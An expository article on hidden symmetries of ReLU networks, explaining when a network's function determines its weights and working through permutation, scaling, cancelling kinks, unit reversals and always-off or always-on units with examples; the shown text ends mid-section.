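# Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks: when the function does not determine the weights

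## When a ReLU network's function determines its weights

Each hidden layer of a ReLU network takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. This is the network's only nonlinear step. The output layer then takes weighted sums of the last hidden layer's results. Training adjusts the weights and constants, but different weights can give exactly the same function from inputs to outputs. In every ReLU network, one can reorder the units in a hidden layer along with their weights, or multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes preserve the function and make no real difference to how the network computes it. For some choices of weights, other changes also preserve the function, so knowing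 the function isn't enough to tell how the network computes its output.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight space where the function determines the weights up to permutation and positive rescaling of hidden units. They also constructed a region where other changes to the weights preserve the function.

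### Fibers and standard symmetries

An architecture is a list of layer widths from input to output, such as (1, 2, 1) for one input, one hidden layer of two units and one output. Depth here means the number of hidden layers; many papers also count the output layer, so their "depth 2" network has one hidden layer. For an input x, the first hidden layer computes h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), entry by entry, the next computes h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on. The output is an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant) of the last hidden layer. Each row of a hidden layer's weight matrix, with the matching entry of its bias vector, defines one ReLU unit. A parameter setting is a choice of all the weights and biases. Its fiber is the set of settings of the same architecture that compute the same function.

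Take this network of architecture (1, 2, 1), which has seven parameters:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 2) − max(0, x + 1) + 4

The function equals 4 for x ≤ −1, 3 − x for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 5x − 3 for x ≥ 1. Its slope changes at its breakpoints, x = −1 and x = 1.

The permutation symmetry exchanges the two units, each with its own weights and bias, which only reorders a sum. The scaling symmetry changes the weights within a unit. Doubling the first unit's incoming weight and bias makes it compute max(0, 4x − 4), and halving its outgoing weight from 3 to 1.5 leaves its contribution at 6·max(0, x − 1). This works for any factor c > 0 because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), but it fails for negative c. Permutation works with any activation function, but scaling requires this proportionality, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that sigmoid and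 tanh lack it. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) cites a theorem that, under a few generic conditions, the function of a deep tanh network determines the architecture and the parameters up to permutations and sign flips. A ReLU network always has a continuum of equivalent settings, with one free scale factor for every hidden unit.

Permutation and scaling are the standard symmetries. A hidden symmetry is a change of parameters that keeps the function the same but is not a combination of standard symmetries. A setting is identifiable if its fiber contains only its images under the standard symmetries. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe such a setting as having "no hidden symmetries", while Grillo and Montúfar use both that phrase and "identifiable".

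The example above is identifiable. Each unit can produce at most one breakpoint, so the breakpoints at −1 and 1 belong to different units. The slope falls by 1 at x = −1 and rises by 6 at x = 1. These changes fix the product of each unit's outgoing weight and the absolute value of its incoming weight. We still need to find whether each unit faces right or left, meaning that it is on to the right or left of its breakpoint. Far to the left, only left-facing units are on, and the slope there is minus the sum of their slope changes. It would be −6 if only the unit at 1 faced left, 1 if only the unit at −1 did, and −5 if both did. The function is flat there, so both units face right, and the output bias must be 4. The fiber therefore consists of two surfaces, one for each order of the units, and each surface has one dimension for each unit's scale factor.

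Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, give a pair of settings for which the argument has no counterpart. Both have architecture (1, 2, 2, 1) and compute max(0, x + 1). In one, only a single unit in each hidden layer contributes to the output. The first-layer unit computes max(0, x + 1) and the second-layer unit passes it on. In the other, the first layer computes max(0, −x) and max(0, x), and the second layer turns these into max(0, 1 − max(0, −x)) and max(0, x). The first of these rises from 0 to 1 between x = −1 and x = 0 and then stays at 1, while the second starts to rise at exactly x = 0, so their sum is max(0, x + 1), with no bend at x = 0. The standard symmetries never move the input at which a unit switches, so no combination of them can turn first-layer units that switch at 0 into one that switches at −1.

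"Symmetry" has a weaker sense here than in most of mathematics. Permutation and scaling transform the whole parameter space without changing the function that any setting computes. A hidden symmetry relates settings within one fiber and need not extend to the whole space. Grigsby and her coauthors showed this in 2022 with a single unit, max(0, ax + b). The settings (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1) both compute the zero function. Some settings arbitrarily close to (0, 0) have positive output near x = 0, but no settings close enough to (0, −1) do. Therefore, no continuous, invertible, function-preserving map of the parameter space can carry one setting to the other.

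### A picture of the regions

With two inputs the breakpoints become lines. Consider

f(x, y) = max(0, max(0, x) + max(0, y) − 1),

whose first hidden layer has two units, one for each input, and whose second has one unit. The first-layer units switch on the two coordinate axes, which are straight lines. The second-layer unit switches where max(0, x) + max(0, y) = 1. Below the horizontal axis the second term is zero, so the boundary is the vertical line x = 1. At the point (1, 0) it meets the axis and turns, runs diagonally to (0, 1), turns again and continues to the left along y = 1. The set of inputs at which a unit switches is its bent hyperplane: flat for a first-layer unit, and able to bend, for a later unit, wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one.

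These three boundaries cut the plane into seven activation regions, within each of which every unit stays either on or off. In four of them the second-layer unit is off and f is zero. These four join into one area, and the parts of the axes inside it don't affect the output. On the other three regions, f equals x + y − 1, x − 1 and y − 1. So f has only four linear regions, which are the largest connected sets on which it is affine. Anyone reconstructing the weights from the function can use only these linear regions, which don't show some of the places where units switch on or off.

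### Exceptions of measure zero and exceptions that fill open sets

Many theorems state that "generic" parameters are identifiable, or that the exceptions are "non-generic". The term "generic" covers two situations that differ greatly in practice.

Suppose two units of a one-hidden-layer network have the same breakpoint, as in 3·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 1). Any two outgoing weights that add up to 5 give the same function, so the network has a hidden symmetry. But the breakpoints coincide only if w₁b₂ = w₂b₁, and even a tiny change to one bias breaks this equality. The parameter settings that satisfy it have measure zero, so a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of producing one.

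A unit in a second hidden layer can be off on every input and stay off when its incoming weights and bias change slightly. Suppose it computes max(0, −u − 2v − 1), where u and v are the outputs of two first-layer units. Since u and v are never negative, the sum inside is at most −1 and the unit always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can then take any value without changing the network's function. Because small changes leave the unit off, the parameter settings with this defect fill an open set, which has positive measure. Grigsby and colleagues gave a lower bound for that measure in 2022. If all parameters come from a distribution symmetric about zero, a unit beyond the first layer with n incoming weights has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of being stably off, because it is off whenever its n weights and its bias are all negative. The bound is 1/8 for n = 2 and 1/2048 for n = 10. A first-layer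 unit cannot be stably off if the inputs range over the whole space, since any non-zero incoming weight makes its sum positive somewhere.

The usual technical definition of "generic" does not exclude the always-off unit. In both papers by Grigsby and her coauthors, a setting is generic if the hyperplanes of each layer are in general position, meaning that any p of them either meet in a set whose dimension is p lower than that of the surrounding space or do not meet at all. Almost every setting is generic in this sense, including almost every setting with an always-off unit. With two or more hidden layers, a generic setting is therefore not necessarily identifiable, and an identifiability theorem has to be stated for specific open sets.

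"Generic" can also restrict which other settings a given setting is compared with. Grillo and Montúfar note that earlier work on networks whose layers never widen found open sets of settings that are identifiable "among generic parameters". This means that no other generic setting computes the same function, though a non-generic one might. In their own theorem, Grillo and Montúfar compare each setting in the open set with all others, generic or not.

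Open exceptions also occur in networks with no wasted units to delete. Grillo and Montúfar call a setting minimal if no strictly smaller sub-architecture, obtained by narrowing some layers, can compute its function. They construct an open set of minimal settings whose fibers still contain a continuum that the standard symmetries do not account for.

### The same function on which inputs?

So far, two parameter settings have counted as computing the same function if they agree on every input, which nobody can check by evaluating a trained network. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) defines identifiability relative to a set X of inputs, and especially considers finite X, for which identifiability means that finitely many samples of the function determine the parameters. A smaller X imposes fewer conditions, so shrinking X can enlarge the fiber but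 never reduce it.

The two-unit network from above gains a hidden symmetry when its inputs are restricted to the interval from 0 to 2. The second unit, max(0, x + 1), is active throughout this interval, so it acts as an affine function there. Raising its bias from 1 to 2 and the output bias from 4 to 5 leaves every output on the interval unchanged. This change is not a symmetry over all inputs, because at x = −1.5 the old network gives 4 and the new one gives 4.5.

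| Inputs on which the outputs must agree | Independent numbers that describe f there | Dimension of the fiber near this setting |
|---|---|---|
| all real x | 5 | 2 |
| −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 4 | 3 |
| x = −2, 0 and 2 only | 3 | 4 |
| 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 | 2 | 5 |

The two dimensions in the first row are the scale factors, and any dimensions beyond two are hidden degrees of freedom. The last two rows show that the position of the inputs matters as well as their number, since three separate points constrain the weights more than a whole interval on which neither unit switches on or off. Six well-placed points, −3, −2, −0.5, 0.5, 2 and 3, constrain the weights as much as the entire line does. The values of f at these points leave only one way to place two breakpoints, so among two-unit networks they determine the function everywhere.

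Grigsby et al. (2022) note that, on a finite batch of inputs, the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can alter the outputs is at most the batch size times the output dimension. Large networks usually have more parameters than this. When they have many more, most directions in parameter space leave the outputs on the batch unchanged to first order. So even if a network's function over all inputs determines its weights up to permutation and rescaling, its outputs on the training data may not.

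Restricted domains also arise inside a network, because a second hidden layer receives only non-negative numbers. Results about a shallow network on the whole input space therefore do not transfer directly to a pair of later layers, so *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses the symmetries within a layer by studying two-layer networks on the non-negative orthant, the set of points with no negative coordinate. The central definition in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) also depends on the domain, since it defines whether a list of symmetries is complete for a class of networks over a given domain X.

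### ReLU or no ReLU on the output

Published claims about networks with one hidden layer appear to conflict, and the 2023 paper by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick contains both. In their survey of earlier work, they write that no such network has hidden symmetries. In their list of mechanisms, they write that the parameter settings with hidden symmetries have positive measure in any architecture with at least one hidden layer, and they cite the 2022 paper.

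The difference lies in the last layer. In 2022 Grigsby and her coauthors applied a ReLU to the output as well. The 2023 paper has a linear output without a bias, and Grillo and Montúfar have an affine one with a bias. An example from the 2022 paper shows the effect, here with numbers filled in:

max(0, −2·max(0, −x − 1) + max(0, x − 1) − 1)

This function is zero up to x = 2 and equals x − 2 from there on. A breakpoint and a slope describe it, but the network has seven parameters, so the fiber has five dimensions near this setting. Scaling accounts for only two of them. The example depends only on the signs of the parameters, so the exception fills an open set. Without the outer ReLU, the function is 2x + 1 up to x = −1, then −1 up to x = 1, then x − 2, so both hidden units' breakpoints are visible. The slope of 2 on the far left is possible only if the unit at −1 is active to the left of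 its breakpoint and the unit at 1 is active to the right of its own, so the setting is identifiable.

The same reasoning covers any network with one hidden layer and an affine output. Suppose its m hidden units switch on at m different hyperplanes and all have non-zero outgoing weights. Any other setting of the weights that computes the same function with m units must also have one unit for each hyperplane, but some units may be active on the opposite side. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), reversing a unit in this way changes the function by an affine term. Reversing a group of units leaves the function unchanged only if the slopes of these terms cancel exactly, which again requires the weights to satisfy an equation. All the exceptions therefore have measure zero.

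The output convention explains the conflict. With a ReLU on the output, the output unit can be always off or can hide a hidden unit's breakpoint, and the 2022 probability bound includes it among the units at risk. With an affine output, those effects require a second hidden layer. The positive-measure statement in the 2023 paper is therefore too broad for that paper's own definition of a network. The paper's claim about "all" networks with one hidden layer should also be changed to "almost all", since networks in which two units share a breakpoint are an exception.

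Results under the older convention, which puts a ReLU on the output, can still be used by counting that output as one more hidden layer. For example, the 2022 findings of Grigsby and colleagues for one hidden layer are relevant to networks with two. From here on, the output layer is affine and has a bias, and "the same function" means equal outputs on every input, except where a claim is limited to a smaller set.

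## Units that share a breakpoint or whose slopes cancel

A network with one hidden layer of n units computes

f(x) = c + a₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + … + aₙ[wₙ·x + bₙ]₊

Here [z]₊ means max(0, z), x has d coordinates, wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight, and c is the output bias. The hidden symmetries of these networks are completely classified when x ranges over the whole input space. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu (2020), in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, identified which changes of weights preserve the function. Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, determined how many units a given function needs and how many settings of the smallest network compute it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gave an algebraic proof and described the exceptional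 settings by explicit polynomial equations. All three start from the inputs where f has no gradient.

### The gradient jump across a hyperplane

Unit j switches between off and on at the hyperplane wⱼ·x + bⱼ = 0. It adds nothing to the gradient of f where it is off and aⱼwⱼ where it is on. Let n be a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the hyperplane. Crossing the hyperplane in the direction of n adds aⱼ‖wⱼ‖n to the gradient if the unit turns on and removes −aⱼ‖wⱼ‖n if it turns off, so the change is the same either way. Dereich and Kassing call the number aⱼ‖wⱼ‖ the unit's kink. Rescaling the unit doesn't change its kink, and neither does swapping its on and off sides.

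Units that switch on the same hyperplane add their kinks. Wherever the total isn't zero, f bends, so f determines both the hyperplane and the total kink there. These hyperplanes and total kinks determine f up to an affine function. If two networks share them, the jumps in their gradients cancel when one function is subtracted from the other, so the difference has a constant gradient and is affine. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* uses a more general version, which holds for any continuous piecewise linear function with any number of outputs. In that version, the jumps may vary from one piece of the boundary to the next, and each jump has one component per output.

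With one hidden layer, the jump must be the same along the whole length of a hyperplane. Dereich and Kassing give a function on the plane whose vertical slope rises by 1 across the right half of the horizontal axis and falls by 1 across the left half, so no network with one hidden layer can compute it, however wide the layer is.

Two settings therefore compute the same function exactly when they have the same total kink on every hyperplane and their outputs match on one region that no hyperplane cuts. In a hidden symmetry, both conditions hold with a different arrangement of units.

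### Several units on one hyperplane

The function 3[x]₊ has a kink of 3 at zero. Two units can produce it as t[x]₊ + (3 − t)[x]₊ for any t, for example as [x]₊ + 2[x]₊ or 5[x]₊ − 2[x]₊. The fiber therefore has one free direction besides the two scale factors. If q units share a hyperplane and are active on the same side of it, only the sum of their kinks matters, so they have q − 1 free directions. With m outputs there are m(q − 1), since the units can divide the kink differently for each output. Petzka and colleagues remove this freedom by merging all such units into one.

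If the two units' kinks add up to zero, as in 2[x]₊ − 2[x]₊, the function does not bend at their shared hyperplane. Moving that hyperplane anywhere else leaves the function unchanged, as long as both units still share it. This gives d degrees of freedom for the hyperplane's position and one more for the size of the cancelling kinks.

Zero weights also leave some parameters free. A unit with aⱼ = 0 contributes nothing, so its incoming weights and bias can take any values. A unit with wⱼ = 0 contributes only the constant aⱼ[bⱼ]₊, which the output bias can replace. Dereich and Kassing give the example of the zero function computed by a single unit. Its fiber has one part where a = 0 and another where w = 0, and it is not a smooth surface where the two parts cross. To avoid such crossings, they study only minimal settings, which use the fewest hidden units that can compute the function.

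### Opposite units

Two units can also share a hyperplane and be on on opposite sides of it. Since [x]₊ − [−x]₊ = x, such a pair can produce a linear function with no breakpoint at all. The place where the two units switch is then arbitrary, because

[x − r]₊ − [r − x]₊ + r = x

for every r. So the pair has one free direction beyond its two scale factors.

Usually the two kinks don't cancel. A pair p[x]₊ + q[−x]₊ equals (p + q)[x]₊ − qx, which is an ordinary unit plus a linear part. Its breakpoint is visible and can't move, and as long as the other units keep their orientation, p and q can't change either. However, the linear part can compensate for the reversal of another unit. For example,

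[x]₊ + [−x]₊ + 3[x − 1]₊ = 4[x]₊ − 2[−x]₊ + 3[1 − x]₊ − 3.

The unit at 1 has changed direction, and the pair at 0 compensates for the change. At x = 2 both sides equal 5, and at x = −1 both equal 1. There are four such settings, up to order and scale, because the pair can be at either breakpoint and the remaining unit can have either direction.

Petzka and colleagues give an example in which six units on three lines cancel completely:

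[x]₊ − [−x]₊ + [y]₊ − [−y]₊ − [x + y]₊ + [−x − y]₊ = 0.

Each unit is active in a different half-plane, so no two are copies of each other. The three pairs produce x, y and −(x + y), which sum to zero, but any three linear functions whose slopes sum to zero would also work. Each pair has three adjustable numbers, two for the slope of its linear function and one for the position of its line. The slopes must cancel in both coordinates, which leaves 9 − 2 = 7 free directions in addition to the six scale factors. The uniqueness proof therefore requires units to have different hyperplanes, not just different half-spaces.

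### Reversing units whose slopes cancel

Hidden symmetries can also occur when every unit has its own hyperplane and no weight is zero. As noted earlier, reversing a unit while keeping its outgoing weight leaves behind an affine term, which for unit j is aⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). If we reverse a set S of units, these leftovers add up, and their slopes cancel exactly when

Σ aⱼwⱼ = 0, with the sum over the units in S.

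What remains is the constant Σ aⱼbⱼ, which the output bias can absorb. Take

f(x) = [x]₊ + [x − 1]₊ − 2[x − 2]₊.

The products aⱼwⱼ are 1, 1 and −2, so they sum to zero, and the leftover is x + (x − 1) − 2(x − 2) = 3. Reversing all three units and raising the output bias by 3 therefore gives the same function.

| x | [x]₊ + [x − 1]₊ − 2[x − 2]₊ | [−x]₊ + [1 − x]₊ − 2[2 − x]₊ + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 2 − 6 + 3 = 0 |
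| 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 |
| 2 | 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 | 0 + 0 − 0 + 3 = 3 |
| 3 | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | 0 + 0 − 0 + 3 = 3 |

These five inputs are enough to prove that the functions agree everywhere. Both functions have their breakpoints at 0, 1 and 2, which divide the line into four intervals. Both are therefore affine on each interval, and the table has two inputs on each, counting endpoints.

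No smaller network computes f, since three breakpoints need at least three units. Unlike trading outgoing weight, this symmetry adds a separate piece to the fiber and leaves its dimension unchanged. No series of small changes that preserve the function leads from one setting to the other, so calculating the free directions at either setting reveals only the three scale factors. The two networks still use their units very differently. At x = −1, every unit of the first is off, while every unit of the second is on and their combined output cancels the bias.

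The reversal condition rarely holds for random weights, but it does hold for some ordinary functions, such as the function f above, which is flat on the far left and far right. With one input, the slope on the far right is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the right-facing units, and the slope on the far left is the same sum over the left-facing units. If both slopes are zero, the sum over all units is zero and the whole layer can be reversed. The same argument works for any number of inputs when applied along each line through the origin. So every network with one hidden layer and a bounded output has this symmetry, provided its units have non-zero weights and distinct hyperplanes.

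A function can have many such reversals. A staircase with ten equal steps needs twenty units. If each step rises with slope 1, their kinks alternate between 1 and −1. Starting with all units facing right, we can reverse any set with as many positive kinks as negative ones. There are 184,756 such sets, counting the empty one, and each gives different weights for the same staircase.

With two inputs, Ramakrishnan gives this pair:

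[x + y − 2]₊ + [−x − 1]₊ + [−y − 1]₊ − 6 = [2 − x − y]₊ + [x + 1]₊ + [y + 1]₊ − 10.

He offers it as a counterexample to a lemma in the 2023 paper by Grigsby and colleagues. The first setting meets the lemma's geometric conditions on how the units' boundaries intersect, so by the lemma, permutation and scaling should account for the whole fiber. But they can't turn the left side into the right.

However, Ramakrishnan's two settings have output biases of −6 and −10, which the networks in the 2023 paper lack. Without an output bias, a reversal also requires Σ aⱼbⱼ = 0. Three units in the plane with different line directions can satisfy both equations only if their lines meet at one point, which the usual general-position condition rules out. Four units have more room:

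[x]₊ + [y]₊ + [x + 2y + 1]₊ + [−2x − 3y − 1]₊ = [−x]₊ + [−y]₊ + [−x − 2y − 1]₊ + [2x + 3y + 1]₊.

The four expressions in the brackets on the left sum to zero, and no three of the lines meet at a point. The function can therefore fail to determine the weights even without an output bias. For one hidden layer, this problem goes away if we also require that no set of units has slopes that cancel.

### How many units a function needs

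If the slopes in a set don't cancel, reversing the set leaves a linear function that another part of the network has to supply. In later layers, units that are always on can supply it. In a single hidden layer on the whole input space, supplying it requires an opposite pair of units. Dereich and Kassing use this fact to find the smallest network for any function that a one-hidden-layer network can compute.

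Suppose f has one output and bends on n ≥ 1 hyperplanes. Every network for f needs at least one unit on each hyperplane. Whichever way these n units face, they can reproduce f up to an affine function. If some choice of directions leaves only a constant, n units suffice. If no choice does, but some choice leaves a slope perpendicular to one of the hyperplanes, a second unit on that hyperplane, facing the other way, can supply the slope, for a total of n + 1 units. Otherwise, the smallest network has n + 2 units. With one input, n + 1 units are always enough, because every slope lies along the same line.

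| Function | Hyperplanes where it bends | Fewest units | Dimension of the minimal fiber | Separate pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [x]₊ + [x − 1]₊ − 2[x − 2]₊ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| [x]₊ + 2x | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| [x]₊ + y | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The first function has 12 pieces because its three units can appear in six orders and face in two combinations of directions. The second equals 3[x]₊ − 2[−x]₊, and its two pieces differ only in the order of the units, so this setting is identifiable even though its two units share a breakpoint. The third equals [x]₊ + [y − r]₊ − [r − y]₊ + r, where r can be any number, which raises the dimension from three to four. Its first unit can also reverse, and the opposite pair then contributes x + y instead of y. No layer with fewer than three units can compute this function, so removing redundant units doesn't always remove hidden symmetries.

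### Conditions for identifiability

Petzka and colleagues prove that two one-hidden-layer networks that compute the same function differ only by permutation and scaling if both meet three conditions: no unit has zero incoming or outgoing weights, all units have different hyperplanes, and no non-empty set of units has slopes aⱼwⱼ that sum to zero. Their proof matches the units of the two networks by their hyperplanes, then uses the last condition to show that matched units have the same orientation.

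The theorem allows the two networks to have different widths, so it places conditions on both. The one-unit network [x]₊ meets these conditions, but a three-unit network computes the same function as [−x]₊ + [x − 5]₊ − [5 − x]₊ + 5. When the widths are equal, checking one network is enough. If that network has n units and n visible hyperplanes, the other network needs all n of its units to produce those hyperplanes and has none left for an opposite pair.

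Ramakrishnan places conditions on only one setting of the weights, but they are stricter than necessary. He requires every sum of the vectors aⱼwⱼ with coefficients 0, 1 or −1 to be nonzero, unless all the coefficients are zero. The network [x]₊ + [x − 1]₊ fails this condition because 1 − 1 = 0, but it is still identifiable because the sums that matter for a reversal are 1, 1 and 2, none of which is zero. His proof combines two networks into one with 2n units, negating the second network's outgoing weights, so the combined network computes zero if the originals agree. After he merges units that face the same way on the same hyperplane, either nothing remains or the remaining units form opposite pairs whose linear parts cancel. For networks with several outputs, he applies the classification to each output separately.

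Each exception requires the weights to satisfy at least one exact equation. Two units share a hyperplane only if the vectors (wᵢ, bᵢ) and (wⱼ, bⱼ) are proportional, which takes d independent equations. The slopes of a set of units cancel only if d equations hold, one for each input coordinate, or up to md equations with m outputs. A zero outgoing weight is a single equation in a network with one output. Because a layer has only finitely many pairs and subsets of units, the exceptions together have measure zero, and weights drawn from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. However, weights rounded to a few bits can satisfy such equations with positive probability. Petzka and colleagues also note that nearly degenerate weights, such as those of two units with almost the same breakpoint, may still matter in practice.

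It is easy to check whether two settings compute the same function by comparing their total kinks on each hyperplane and their affine functions on one region. Finding whether a setting has a reversed partner can be much harder. With one input and distinct breakpoints, it means deciding whether some of the numbers aⱼwⱼ sum to zero. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

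## Units that are always off or always on

In a network with a single hidden layer, defined on the whole input space, hidden symmetries require exact equations between weights. From the second hidden layer on, they can arise just because a unit's weights and bias have certain signs. A unit's inputs there are never negative, so the hyperplane where it would switch on or off can miss all of them. The unit is then either off for every input and contributes nothing, or on for every input and acts as an affine function.

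### Which signs keep a unit from switching

A unit computes [w·h + b]₊, where h lists the outputs of the d units in the previous layer. If h can be any point in the non-negative orthant, the unit is always off when all its weights and its bias are negative. When they are all positive, w·h + b is at least b, so the unit is always on.

With any other combination of non-zero signs, the unit switches somewhere. If the weights have mixed signs, a large enough input with a positive weight makes the sum positive, and a large enough input with a negative weight makes it negative. If all the weights have one sign and the bias has the other, the sum has the bias's sign at h = 0 and the opposite sign when the inputs are large. So only two of the 2ᵈ⁺¹ sign patterns prevent switching.

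Small changes don't affect either pattern. The earlier example, max(0, −h₁ − 2h₂ − 1), stays off as long as neither weight nor the bias becomes positive, so each of them can change by up to 1. A weight of exactly zero gives no such margin. The unit max(0, −h₁ − 1) is also always off, but if its weight on h₂ becomes even slightly positive, it turns on when h₂ is large. Grigsby and colleagues therefore require the always-off units in their 2023 list of mechanisms to stay off under all sufficiently small changes to the network's parameters, and call such units "stably unactivated".

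If the first hidden layer has no more units than the network has inputs and its weight vectors are linearly independent, the equation W₁x + b₁ = h has a solution x for every h, so the layer's outputs fill the whole orthant. The signs of a second-layer unit's parameters then determine whether it switches.

With a wider first layer, second-layer units whose weights have mixed signs can also be always off or always on. If the network has one input x and its first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), then h₂ never exceeds h₁. So the second-layer unit max(0, h₂ − 2h₁ − 1) is always off, and max(0, 2h₁ − h₂ + 1) is always on. Both stay that way after small changes to any weight or bias.

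### The free parameters of an always-off unit

Let m be the number of units in the next layer, or the number of outputs if the unit is in the last hidden layer. The m outgoing weights of an always-off unit can take any real values, and its d incoming weights and bias can take any values that are not positive. Scaling accounts for one of these d + m + 1 free parameters, so the unit adds d + m hidden degrees of freedom. This agrees with Grigsby and colleagues, who say that in a network of constant width such a unit should lower the functional dimension by twice the width, or 20 at width 10.

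None of these parameters receives a gradient. The incoming weights and bias have no effect while the unit is off, and the outgoing weights have no effect because the unit's output is zero. In 2022 Grigsby and colleagues used these zero derivatives to prove that a network with a stably off unit cannot reach the maximum functional dimension of its architecture. Gradient descent on the training loss also doesn't change the unit's parameters while it is off. Training the earlier layers can't turn on a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs remain non-negative whatever those layers do. But training those layers can turn on a unit such as max(0, h₂ − 2h₁ − 1), which is off only because of the particular first layer before it.

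The fiber also extends beyond the region where the unit is off. If all the unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values, including those of another unit in the layer. The two units are then copies, and we can shift outgoing weight from the other unit to this one, as in the previous section, until the other has none left and its own incoming weights and bias can take any values. The function stays the same throughout, so a continuous path in the fiber exchanges the two units. In an identifiable network, different orders of the units lie in separate pieces of the fiber, but a single always-off unit connects all the orders of its layer.

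A spare unit can also become always on. For example, on non-negative inputs,

[h₁ + h₂ − 1]₊ = (h₁ + h₂) + [1 − h₁ − h₂]₊ − 1.

The left side needs only one unit, so a two-unit layer can compute it with the second unit always off. On the right side, the second unit computes h₁ + h₂ and the first unit is reversed. With one output, both settings have nine parameters. Small parameter changes can alter the function in only four independent ways at the first setting but six at the second, so the fiber has five dimensions near the first and three near the second. Grigsby and colleagues had already shown in 2022, using a one-input network, that functional dimension can vary within a fiber.

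*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* describes the full fiber of one ReLU layer on non-negative inputs, meaning all the weights that produce the same function, by listing the possible roles of each unit. A unit may switch between off and on at a hyperplane where the function bends, belong to a group whose kinks cancel on a shared hyperplane, be always on, or be always off. For each assignment of roles and directions, the allowed weights satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. The kinks on each hyperplane must add up to the correct total, the always-on and always-off units must have the right signs, and the units active on one chosen region must sum to the correct affine function there.

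### Shifting the bias of an always-on unit

An always-on unit affects the output, so its parameters are less free than those of an always-off unit. Suppose a unit computes p = 2h₁ + h₂ + 1, and a unit in the next layer receives 3p + 4. If we raise the first unit's bias from 1 to 2, p rises by 1 on every input, and lowering the next unit's bias from 4 to 1 cancels this. If the first unit feeds several units, each one's bias must fall by that unit's weight on p. The first unit's bias can rise without limit or fall to zero. Below zero, the unit would switch off near h = 0, and the next layer's biases could no longer cancel the change.

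One always-on unit therefore adds one hidden degree of freedom, compared with d + m for an always-off unit. The number grows faster when a layer has several always-on units.

### Mixing several always-on units

Suppose r units in a layer are always on. Let V be the r × d matrix of their incoming weights, v the vector of their biases, U the m × r matrix of their outgoing weights, and u the next layer's biases. Together, they contribute

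U(Vh + v) + u = UVh + (Uv + u)

to the sums in the next layer. Only the product UV and the vector Uv + u matter.

For any invertible r × r matrix X, replacing V with XV, v with Xv and U with UX⁻¹ leaves both UV and Uv + u unchanged, because UX⁻¹X = U. Each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the new outgoing weights undo the mixing. This works only if the new units are also always on, so XV and Xv must have no negative entries. If all the entries of V and v are positive, every X close enough to the identity matrix meets this condition.

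The matrix X has r² entries. Positive diagonal matrices only rescale each unit, which is a standard symmetry, so mixing adds r² − r new dimensions. Each of the r biases can also shift separately into the next layer, which adds r more, for a total of r² dimensions beyond scaling. For generic weights with r ≤ d and r ≤ m, this count is exact, because every other way to factor UV comes from some X.

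In an example with r = 2, two always-on units p and q feed two units in the next layer. Each row of this table gives a different setting, but the next layer always receives z₁ = 5h₁ + 5h₂ + 4 and z₂ = −2h₁ + h₂ − 1.

| p | q | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 | 3h₁ + h₂ + 2 | 2p + q | p − q |
| 4h₁ + 3h₂ + 3 | 3h₁ + h₂ + 2 | 2p − q | p − 2q |
| h₂ + 0.2 | h₁ + 0.6 | 5p + 5q | p − 2q |
| h₂ | h₁ | 5p + 5q + 4 | p − 2q − 1 |

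The second row replaces p with p + q. More generally, we can replace p with p + sq, whose weights are 1 + 3s and 2 + s, for any s ≥ −1/3. We can also replace q with q + tp, whose weights are 3 + t and 1 + 2t, for any t ≥ −1/2. If we make both replacements, we need st ≠ 1, because otherwise the two new units would be proportional. At the lower limits of s and t, each new unit depends on only one input, and rescaling gives the third row. The last row then moves both biases into the next layer. The r² = 4 hidden degrees of freedom are s, t and the two bias shifts.

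The weights of an individual always-on unit are therefore weak evidence of its role. The weight of q in z₁ is positive in the first row and negative in the second. Both units combine h₁ and h₂ in the first row, but in the last row each copies only one of them.

If every unit in a layer is always on, the layer is linear, and the next layer depends only on the product of its incoming and outgoing weight matrices. When this layer and its neighbours all have width 10, it has 100 hidden degrees of freedom.

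### Compensating for reversed units

Always-on units can also make up for the reversal of units that do switch. On non-negative inputs, an always-on unit may be able to absorb the affine term that a reversal leaves behind:

(3h₁ + 2h₂ + 2) + [h₁ − h₂ − 1]₊ = (4h₁ + h₂ + 1) + [1 + h₂ − h₁]₊.

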